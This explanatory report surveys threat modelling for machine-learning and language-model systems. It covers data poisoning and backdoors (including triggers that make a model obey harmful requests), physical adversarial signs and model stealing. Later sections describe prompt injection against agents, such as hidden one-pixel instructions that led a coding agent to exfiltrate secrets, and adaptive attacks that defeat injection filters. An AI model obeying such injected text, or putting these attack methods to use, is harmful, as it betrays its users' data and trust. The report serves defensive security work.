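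A developer can test this route without trusting the supplier by running its own tests on a sample of solutions and investigating every case where the supplier's checker disagrees. The sample has to be large to reliably catch any of 25 tasks in 10,000. A random sample of 100 tasks would miss all 25 about 78 per cent of the time, and a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 7 per cent of the time.

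### When the agent keeps learning

An agent that learns after release has no clear end to its training. Xu notes that training and testing alternate for "lifelong" agents, which face one task after another. Kiourti and colleagues warn against using continual learning in critical applications where developers cannot shield the learning algorithm from attackers. Neither tested an attack on such an agent.

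If a traffic-light agent keeps learning at the junction, every driver can immediately affect its observations and rewards, so "no access during training" is false even if the operator makes no mistake with passwords or firewalls. The same applies to energy-trading bots that keep learning on the live market.

The small percentages in the experiments can make this look easier than it is. At one junction making a decision every five seconds, TrojDRL's 20,000 poisoned observations would take about 28 hours of tampering, and its 80 million training observations would take nearly 13 years to collect. If 100 junctions pooled their experience, they would collect 80 million observations in about 46 days, and an attacker could spread the tampering across all of them, at about 22 seconds per junction per day.

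An operator can separate use from training again by updating the policy only at set times, with the data checks and saved earlier versions that Zhang and colleagues plan for. Testing the updated policy on normal traffic would catch a general decline but probably not a backdoor, and a slow attack might already have affected the saved versions.

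## Excluded routes that proved open, and exclusions that held

In the cases below, from image recognition and language models, researchers or operators gave a reason for treating a route as closed, and other people then tried that route. Some of these exclusions failed within months, while others partly held.

### Road signs seen from a moving car

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that ordinary driving would protect a car from altered road signs. The car's camera sees a sign from many distances and angles as it approaches, so an alteration might work from one spot, but the car would read the sign correctly from most others. It could then take a majority vote over the video frames.

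To test this, they altered pictures of stop signs with three standard attack methods, printed them and photographed the prints. From half a metre, the YOLO detector found 65 per cent of the unaltered signs but only 29 per cent of those altered by the most effective method. From 1.5 metres, it found 28 per cent of the unaltered signs and 27 per cent of the altered ones, so the alteration had almost no effect. They also drove towards printed signs fixed to a real stop sign, and the detector rarely made a mistake.

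The experiment was weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector already missed 72 per cent of the ordinary signs, so an attack had little room to increase the miss rate. One coarser pattern worked better from farther away. The main weakness was that none of the three methods took distance or angle into account when choosing the alteration. Their failure showed that existing attacks stopped working under movement, but it did not show that every attack would. Lu and colleagues recognised this and asked whether anyone could construct an alteration that worked under most viewing conditions.

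Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did so by including the viewing conditions in the search:

maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))] over x′, with t drawn from T

x is the original object, x′ the altered one and y the wrong answer the attacker wants. Each t is one view of the object, defined by conditions such as distance, angle and light level, and T is the full range of views. The second term penalises alterations that look very different from the original, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At every step, the algorithm samples several views and adjusts the alteration to work better on average across them. A wider range of views generally requires a more visible alteration.

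In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) applied a similar idea to a real stop sign, using black and white stickers that looked like graffiti. They filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour. The network classified it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign in most frames, so a majority vote across frames would also have been wrong.

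Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied in October 2017 with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They pointed out that Eykholt's network was a classifier, which labels a picture already cropped to the sign. A car needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in the whole scene. They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt's own videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The objection was fair, since Eykholt and colleagues had controlled the cropping by hand.

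The exclusion held for about two months. In December, three of the same four researchers fooled both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), but they needed large, obvious changes, and two of their three printed signs worked only occasionally. *ShapeShifter* (2018) adapted Athalye's method to Faster R-CNN. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) changed their own method to lower the highest stop-sign probability anywhere in the scene, and simulated signs of different sizes in different positions.

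| Altered object | System under attack | Share of images in which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| Printed turtle, 100 photos (Athalye) | Classifier | 82% read as a rifle |
| Printed baseball, 100 photos (Athalye) | Classifier | 59% read as an espresso |
| Stop sign with stickers, moving car (Eykholt, 2017) | Classifier, cropped images | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with poster, outdoors (Eykholt, 2018) | YOLO detector | 72.5% |
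| Stop sign with stickers, outdoors (Eykholt, 2018) | YOLO detector | 63.5% |
| Poster designed for YOLO, outdoors (Eykholt, 2018) | Faster R-CNN detector | 40.2% |

### Commercial cars

These detectors were research models, and a production car adds other software around the network. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four recent cars from popular brands past altered signs. They rebuilt three published attacks, designed each on two public models, and tested the six resulting versions on every sign each car could recognise. This gave 30 combinations, each run three times.

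Only two combinations worked. Both hid a stop sign from the same car, and each succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks transferred from one research model to another.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs explains part of the difference. Three of the four cars remembered a sign for at least a minute after it disappeared, even if they had seen it for only a second. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each, it has only a 35 per cent chance of succeeding at all ten.

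The same memory makes it easier to fool the car into seeing a sign that does not exist, because one false detection is enough. If a fake sign had a 10 per cent chance of being detected at each of ten moments, it would succeed 65 per cent of the time. A team that relied on the memory to rule out attacks that hide signs would therefore have to reconsider attacks that fake them.

However, memory cannot fully explain the results, because the car that both attacks worked on had memory, and the only car without it resisted all six. Four cars are too few to separate the effect of memory from other differences between manufacturers.

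Researchers are still developing these attacks. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) puts patches along the edges of traffic signs, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) aims for patches that work on detectors other than the one they were designed on. A car's movement is not a general defence, but a published attack will not necessarily work on every car, so a manufacturer would have to test its own system and repeat the tests as the attacks change.

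### Keeping the model secret

The attackers in Wang's tests never saw inside the cars' software. They relied on their attacks transferring from substitute models to the cars. How well an attack had transferred between research models said little about how well it would transfer to a car:

| Attack | Success on other research models, as first reported | Commercial combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
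| Eykholt's method (RP₂) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack with the best record failed on every car, although its inventors had once used it successfully on a commercial vehicle.

Two successes in 30 do not justify ruling out transfer attacks, because that rate describes an attacker who picks one combination blindly and gets one try. Somebody who wants to attack a particular model of car can rent one, as Wang and colleagues did, and drive it past several designs. Each run is in effect a query, because the dashboard shows the result. For the vulnerable car, 18 runs, three for each of six designs, would have revealed two that worked.

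Three successes in three runs do not prove that an attack always works, since an attack that works 37 per cent of the time would succeed in all three about one time in 20. An attacker could do more runs. Keeping the software secret does not prevent this kind of search, which requires only the car. In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues went further and assumed that attackers could reverse-engineer a close copy of a car's model. Wang and colleagues report that nobody has yet found a generally effective way to do that with commercial sign-recognition systems.

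Queries can also reveal part of a model directly. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers, g(x), by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word):

z = W g(x)

There may be tens of thousands of scores in z, but all of them depend on the same h numbers. If an attacker works out the full list of scores for more than h prompts, the additional lists are combinations of earlier ones. The attacker can find h by counting the lists collected before this starts to happen. The attacker can also recover W from the lists, apart from a change of coordinates that would leave every score the same.

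Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted the final projection matrix from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They found that the models' hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048 respectively, which OpenAI had not confirmed. They also found the hidden dimension of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its full matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

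*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists what researchers had stolen from large language models by then: the method a model uses to choose its next word, some prompts and the last layer. These are isolated components, far from a working copy. This evidence refutes the assumption that outsiders cannot learn any of a model's parameters, but not the assumption that they cannot copy an entire production model through queries. A team that follows Kerckhoffs's principle would not depend on either assumption.

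### Buying a share of the training data

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can change some of the training data. A developer could reasonably object that nobody had explained how an outsider would do that to a dataset with hundreds of millions of entries. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) addresses this objection.

Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, because the images take up too much space or raise privacy and copyright problems. Each developer downloads the images later. This is safe only if every address still leads to the image the dataset's maintainer saw. But website owners sometimes let their domain names expire, and anyone can buy an expired name and put different images at the old addresses.

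Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the share ranged from 0.02 to 0.79 per cent across the ten datasets and was generally higher for older ones. Some earlier poisoning attacks had needed to control only 0.01 per cent of the data. But those attackers could also rewrite the captions, and the buyer of a domain controls only the images, so buying domains would not guarantee an effect on the model.

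A second attack needs only a few minutes of access. Wikipedia regularly publishes a snapshot of all its articles, copying them in a predictable order. An attacker can work out when a given article will be copied and edit it just before. Editors undo vandalism on the live page within minutes on average, but the harmful text stays in the snapshot and can reach training data from there.

The maintainers could close the first route with little effort by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file, so that developers can reject any image that has changed. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets added such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The checks also reject harmless changes, such as resizing, and miss images that were already poisoned when the maintainer collected them. For the Wikipedia route, the proposed remedies are to copy the articles in random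 order or to wait before accepting new edits.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind, which suggested that the route was unused. But since an attack would cost $60, the lack of known attacks no longer justified calling the route impractical.

### Why percentages mislead

A developer who accepts that outsiders can insert some text might still rely on the size of the training set for protection. If an attacker needs to poison 0.1 per cent of it, as earlier work on language models assumed, larger models should be safer because developers train them on more text.

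Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this with four sizes of language model, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in all.

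The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100 documents, it failed. With 250, it worked at every size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The table uses Souly and colleagues' average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document to compare this result with the 0.1 per cent assumption:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents needed if the threshold were 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of the tokens |
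|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, the percentage assumption overstates the attacker's work by a factor of about 600. The error grows with the dataset. If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, doubling the clean text halves the share it needs, but a developer who still assumed 0.1 per cent would think the attacker had to write twice as many documents. Collecting more of the web may also help the attacker, because it adds places to plant those documents.

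Souly and colleagues got similar results in other settings. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than the share. The same was true when they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

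The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is not fixed. Attacks needed more examples when many of the poisoned ones fell into the same training batch, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. The experiments that trained models from scratch stopped at 13 billion parameters and tested only backdoors that produce gibberish, a simple behaviour to teach, so 250 documents may not be enough for a much larger model or a subtler backdoor. The results still show that a percentage measured at one model size is a poor basis for ruling out poisoning at another. The thresholds reported for poisoned human preferences need the same caution.

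Together, the two studies weaken both reasons for ruling out poisoning, that outsiders cannot get their data into the training set and that they could not get in enough to matter. Carlini's prices cannot simply be multiplied by Souly's counts to estimate the cost of an attack, though, because the prices are for images and the counts are for text.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one model without handing over their data. For example, a server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains it on its owner's data and sends back only the changes to the parameters. The server averages these changes, updates the model and starts another round.

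In federated learning, anyone who controls a participating phone can send false model updates, so the operator cannot claim that outsiders have no access during training. The operator can rule out poisoning only by arguing that an attacker could control too few phones to matter. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this argument under conditions like those of real services in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022). They found that realistic shares of compromised devices did little harm, even when the server used only simple defences.

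Suppose 1,000 phones take part in a round and the server limits each phone's change to a length of 1. One dishonest phone can then move the average by at most 0.001. Without the limit, it could send a change 1,000 times as large and largely decide the result. The exclusion therefore depends on the limit as well as the share of phones an attacker controls. Controlling 1 per cent of the phones would also be expensive in a service with 100 million users, since it would take a million phones.

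This seems to conflict with Souly's result, in which the share hardly mattered, probably because honest data counteracts the two kinds of attack to different degrees. When an attacker tries to make a shared model worse at everything, nearly every honest phone counteracts the attack in every round. In Souly's experiments, the clean text taught the models almost nothing about the trigger, so it did little to counteract the backdoor. If so, small shares should be more dangerous in federated learning when the attacker wants a backdoor on some rare input.

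Shejwalkar and colleagues concentrated on attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, so their result does not settle whether federated learning can be backdoored. Researchers have disagreed about that for years. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences for federated learning, cites both "Can you really backdoor federated learning?" and a paper subtitled "Yes, you really can backdoor federated learning".

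An operator could therefore rule out general sabotage but not backdoors. Sabotage could not be ruled out either if the service accepted devices without checking that they were real, because one computer could then pose as thousands of phones, much as the spammer opened extra accounts.

### Signs that an exclusion is weak

The assumptions that failed were of four kinds, and each showed a weakness that someone could have noticed without knowing the attack in advance.

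| Kind of assumption | Case | What someone could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle defeats every attack | Movement protects road signs | The only evidence was the failure of attacks that nobody had adapted to the obstacle |
| The attacker lacks some knowledge | The model is secret | Outsiders could rent the product or query it |
| Something has stayed as it was | Web addresses still lead to the original images | Time passed between the maintainer's check and the download, and nobody checked again |
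| The attack needs too much | Poisoning takes 0.1 per cent of the data | The threshold was a percentage, and nobody had tested whether it stayed the same as the dataset grew |

The federated-learning exclusion is better supported because it rests on how many devices are fake or compromised, which limits the attacker's influence, and Shejwalkar and colleagues tested it at realistic values. An operator can also estimate that number over time.

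Assumptions of the third kind are often the easiest to test. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some test environments they had assumed were isolated were not. A team can check for this by trying to reach the outside from inside the environment.

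## Language-model agents: removing a route by design

A check like this shows only whether an assumption is true when the check is run. Sometimes a team can instead build the system so that the assumption stays true whatever an attacker sends. This matters most for agents, which are language models with tools for tasks such as searching a mailbox, opening web pages or sending messages. Nobody can check in advance that everything an agent reads is harmless, though its users would like to assume so.

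### Text that works as an instruction

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that an agent will read, and the agent carries it out. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the user's request and the outside text reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so the model cannot reliably tell which instructions came from whom. In his example, an attacker e-mails someone's assistant and claims that its owner wants password-reset messages forwarded to the attacker and then deleted.

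Designers of an agent that reads e-mail or web pages can't safely assume that the content is trustworthy. Anyone who knows the address can send an e-mail, and a useful-looking web page can contain text that people don't notice. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes how the firm PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's programming tool, in a 2025 demonstration. PromptArmor hid an instruction in one-pixel type in a web guide for programmers. The agent read the guide, collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by opening a malicious site.

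On a data flow diagram, the web page and the user's request come from different sides of a trust boundary, but nothing inside the model enforces that boundary.

### Combinations of access

An injected instruction can do only what the agent's tools allow. Willison argues that an attacker can steal data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. These three conditions form an AND node on an attack tree, so removing any one of them closes the route.

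The third, a way to send data out, is the easiest to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image or shows a link for the user to click, because the address can contain the stolen data. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of attack, and says the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave. Users who connect tools from different suppliers do not get that protection.

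Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea beyond data theft. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A session lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context window (the text the model works from). An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

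An agent that follows the rule can still do harm. With only A and C, it could post spam on other people's websites, and Meta lists spam among the threats that the rule does not address. The session limit can also fail if the agent saves notes, because an instruction copied into a note could return in the next session, when the agent might treat the note as its own.

### An e-mail assistant with one capability removed

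Suppose an assistant can read new mail from anyone, search old mail, send messages and delete them. The attacker can only send the user an e-mail. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives three goals for such an attacker: stealing data, sending messages in the user's name, and hiding information from the user. A fourth is to make the assistant give the user false information.

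The team considers removing the ability to send mail, or limiting it to colleagues:

| Attack route | Capabilities used | If the assistant cannot send mail | If it can write only to colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy old messages to the attacker | Read, search, send | Closed, provided it also cannot load images or show links | Closed on the same condition |
| Ask a colleague to approve a payment | Read, send | Closed | Open |
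| Delete a security warning | Read, delete | Open | Open |
| Put a false statement in a summary | Read | Open | Open |

Beurer-Kellner et al. warn against treating messages as safe because they are limited to colleagues. A request from a known colleague may be what the attacker needs. If the colleague also has an assistant, it could pass stolen text on.

With sending, images and links removed, the assistant no longer meets Willison's conditions for data theft. It still has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, because deleting a message changes state. To satisfy the rule, the team would also have to make the assistant ask for approval before it deletes anything.

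If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, all four routes close unless an attacker takes over a trusted account or a trusted sender forwards the attacker's text. But the assistant then cannot summarise mail from strangers. If it instead loses only its access to old mail, the last three routes stay open.

The team could also keep every capability and ask the user to approve each action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a careful user would notice a wrong recipient but might miss data encoded in invisible characters. Approval is also harder by voice than on a desktop, and Meta warns that users may confirm without looking.

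### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer designs that keep more of the agent's capabilities. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
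| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change what those actions handle, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | Change the second model's output, which the first handles without seeing it |
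| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the first step, such as the choice of database query |

A user might ask a plan-then-execute assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans two actions, reading the calendar and sending a message to the boss's address. An attacker who sends the user a calendar invitation cannot use it to add a third action or change the address, but can use it to rewrite the message.

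The pattern gives less protection when the user asks the assistant to reply to a stranger's e-mail with whatever information it requests. The plan must then include a search, and the stranger's text influences what the assistant searches for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a hidden instruction in the e-mail could make the assistant also look up other sensitive information and encode it in the reply.

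They expect little loss of usefulness for most e-mail tasks, because the order of actions seldom depends on what a message contains. The loss is greater for an agent that answers questions from a database, because a model without access to the results of its first query cannot determine whether another is needed.

### How CaMeL separates planning from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a working version of the code-then-execute pattern. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its mechanism. If a user asks for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie, a single CaMeL agent would work as follows:

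1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside data.
2. It writes a short Python program that fetches the records, summarises them and sends the summary to Julie.
3. An interpreter runs the program and stores the records in a variable, which the planning model never sees.
4. A second, "quarantined" model writes the summary. It has no tools.
5. The interpreter tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against any security policies, such as a ban on sending private data to people who may not read it.

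An applicant could hide an instruction in their record to e-mail all the data to an outside address. The instruction might spoil the summary, but it cannot add an e-mail to a program that the planning model has already written. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

Under the exclusion rule, the route requires the attacker's text to reach the planning model, and the interpreter prevents that. Instead of assuming that the records are harmless, the team has to assume that the interpreter works correctly and that the tool descriptions are accurate, and these assumptions are much easier to check.

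### What CaMeL stopped and what it cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where a lead agent delegates work to specialist agents. They adapted AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, and ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement. The table shows how many succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
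| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all worked the same way. The lead agent copied text from an outside source into its instructions to another agent, and that agent's planning model treated the text as part of a trusted request. Each agent kept to its own plan, but the system as a whole carried out the attacker's instructions. One component's assumption failed when another supplied its input, which is the kind of problem Hernan and colleagues warned that joining components can cause.

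Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so an agent cannot pass on an attacker's text as a command.

Agents complete fewer tasks when they use CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of 112 usable multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any, so the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

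Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of AgentDojo tasks. This figure needs checking, because their reference for it leads to a different paper. They work for a security company and propose additions to CaMeL, but some of their criticisms follow from its design. CaMeL uses two models, which requires more calls, so a task that involves ten e-mails could take over ten seconds. A large organisation would also have to maintain security policies for hundreds of tools.

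Several routes remain open even if the interpreter works perfectly:

- **Altered content.** An injection can change a summary or an address that the quarantined model extracts. Security policies could block some of the resulting actions, but Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any.
- **Choice of branch.** If the program pays an invoice only when it is overdue, a false date can trigger the payment. The attacker has used an action that was already in the plan.
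- **The user's own request.** CaMeL trusts this completely, so a user who pastes in an attacker's text gives it to the planning model.
- **Side channels.** A program might open a web page once for every unpaid invoice. Whoever runs the page can count the visits and learn the number of invoices.
- **The user.** A summary can repeat an instruction from the attacker, and the user might follow it.

### Filters and attackers who adapt

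Many other defences leave the agent's access unchanged and try to detect injected instructions or make the model ignore them. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks. An attacker who can keep sending messages needs only one to get through, and can learn from the ones that fail.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Their automated attacks followed a loop: propose some texts, score how well each works, keep the best and use them to write new ones. Eight of the ten defences against prompt injection appear below. Where the researchers report a rate for fixed attacks from a benchmark, the table includes it:

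| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to separate trusted from untrusted | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector | – | Over 90% each |
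| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | – | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its tool calls | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

MELON depended partly on keeping the wording of its second request secret. The search found attacks that worked even when the attacker did not know that wording. An attacker who knew the method could tell the model to ignore the injected instruction whenever its task was to summarise a file.

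The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

These rates do not predict how often a single malicious e-mail would work, because the researchers deliberately gave attackers plenty of computing power and, for some detectors, gave the search access to the confidence score. Someone who e-mails a stranger's assistant may get no response. But an attacker could first practise on their own copy of a commercial assistant, so a team would need a good reason to rule out such practice. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, because these are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

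CaMeL was not among the 12 defences, and its low rates also come from a benchmark's fixed attacks. Spotlighting did almost as well on a similar test before adaptive attackers defeated it. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that GPT-5.5's 0 per cent without CaMeL may likewise reflect the limits of the benchmark. The case for CaMeL therefore rests mainly on its mechanism. Rewording an injection can help it past a filter but does not give it a path to the planning model. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's inventors, co-wrote both studies, so independent tests would be useful.

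### Severity scores and access

A team that cannot close every route must decide which to address first. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 works on attacking and defending systems built on language models. They applied STRIDE to four typical deployments, including a chatbot on a user's device and an assistant agent, and scored the threats with CVSS, a standard ten-point scale for software vulnerabilities.

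A CVSS score combines impact with exploitability, which includes how the attacker reaches the system and what privileges they need. Two entries in the review differ only in the privileges required. Inferring personal attributes from a model's answers requires low privileges and scores 5.3. Recovering text from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the system, requires high privileges and scores 4.4. Impact is 3.6 for both, but exploitability falls from 1.6 to 0.7.

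Running the model on the user's device instead of an external server lowers the score for user impersonation from 6.4 to 5.0, because the attacker then needs physical access. It also makes the model easier for attackers to study or copy, so the lower score for this one threat does not mean the whole system is safer.

For agents that read messages, the review gives "agent infection", which includes worms that spread between assistants, a CVSS score of 7.5. The score assumes that the attacker needs no privileges. If the agent accepted messages only from people with an ordinary account, the score would fall to 7.1. That small drop is reasonable if accounts are free, but it would understate the benefit if the operator gave accounts only to trusted staff.

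Moia and colleagues acknowledge that the scores reflect their own judgement. They give the theft of user data a low CVSS score of 3.1, but a second method, the OWASP Risk Rating, rates the same threat as high. The CVSS score is based on only a small loss of confidentiality. If the loss were large, as it could be for an assistant that can search a whole mailbox, the score would rise to 5.3 with no change in the attacker's access.

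## Checking a threat model and keeping it current

Severity scores and exclusions cover only listed threats, and analysts miss many threats even when they follow a method. A team therefore needs to know how accurate its method is, have someone review the result, and revisit the analysis when the system changes.

### How much STRIDE finds

Scandariato and colleagues measured the accuracy of STRIDE over three years of a university course, with 57 master's students in teams of three to five. The teams analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. The system had no security features in the first two years, but in the third year the teams added logins and access controls before analysing it. To mark the reports, the researchers worked out which threats in the standard STRIDE catalogue applied to the system and checked which of them each team had found.

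| Average per team | First two years (10 teams) | Third year (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Share of applicable threats that the team missed | 64% | 69% |

The figure of 1.8 counts only the time spent finding threats. With the time spent writing them up, it falls to 0.9.

The best team found 53 valid threats and missed 2, while the worst found 8 and missed 52. Without the best team, the average share of threats missed in the first two years would rise from 64 to 71 per cent. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats, and the students did not seem to realise how many they had missed.

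Some of the wrong threats came from misreading the assumptions. For example, teams reported threats to the system's logs even though, according to the instructions, it kept none. The missed threats are a more serious problem, because overlooking a route has the same effect as ruling it out but leaves no written assumption to check later.

The analysis still improved the students' work. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams assumed that the system had a way to authenticate its users, although the assignment required them to specify one. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, secure channels for login details and sessions that expire.

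### Professionals and learning systems

These results may not apply to professionals. The students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who had at most two hours of training, but the students had never used STRIDE in practice. Scandariato and colleagues cite studies in which students did about as well as professionals at other tasks, such as selecting software requirements, but those studies do not show that students are as good at finding threats.

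Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, summarise two studies of professionals. In one, 25 practitioners produced very accurate results, but with a method called Center of Gravity rather than STRIDE. The other identified 21 challenges in five software projects that used STRIDE. Tuma and Mbaka also note from earlier experiments that non-experts report mostly tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, while experts cover the STRIDE categories more evenly.

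Their own paper is a plan to repeat earlier STRIDE experiments and compare participants by gender, education and nationality. It contains no results, and the participants will again be students. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024) is also a plan. The researchers have piloted it with 41 students and intend to recruit professionals for the main study.

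The publishing system in the student experiment did not learn from data, and the catalogue that supplied the correct answers covers ordinary software. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a team had considered how an attacker could influence training.

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, studied a system closer to a learning system. They applied three methods designed for AI to a company's software, which uses language models to process customers' e-mails and write market reports, and compared the threats they found with OWASP's list of ten major risks for language-model applications. The methods gave limited help with software supply chains and with risks that involve people. Seven members of the company's development team rated the methods after reading a report, without carrying out the analysis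 themselves, so the study does not measure how many threats professionals would find.

### Language models as assistants

Researchers have also tested whether language models can find threats. The results depend heavily on the reference answers and on what counts as a match.

Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and tested it against 243 threats that experts had listed in 15 published case studies. The tool analysed each case 30 times and produced three threats per STRIDE category each time, or 8,100 in total. A separate model scored how similar each of these was in meaning to the expert threats in the same category, with 1 for identical, and the average score was 0.51.

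Grofsky counted a run as successful if at least one pair of threats scored 0.7 or more. A case passed if significantly more than half of its runs succeeded, and 14 of the 15 cases passed.

This is an easy test to pass. The average case has about 16 expert threats, each compared with three generated threats. A run succeeds if only one of these roughly 49 comparisons is a match, even if it misses the other 15 expert threats. Only 7 per cent of all comparisons reached 0.7. The test shows that AegisShield often produces a threat that an expert also listed, but not how much of an expert's analysis it would reproduce.

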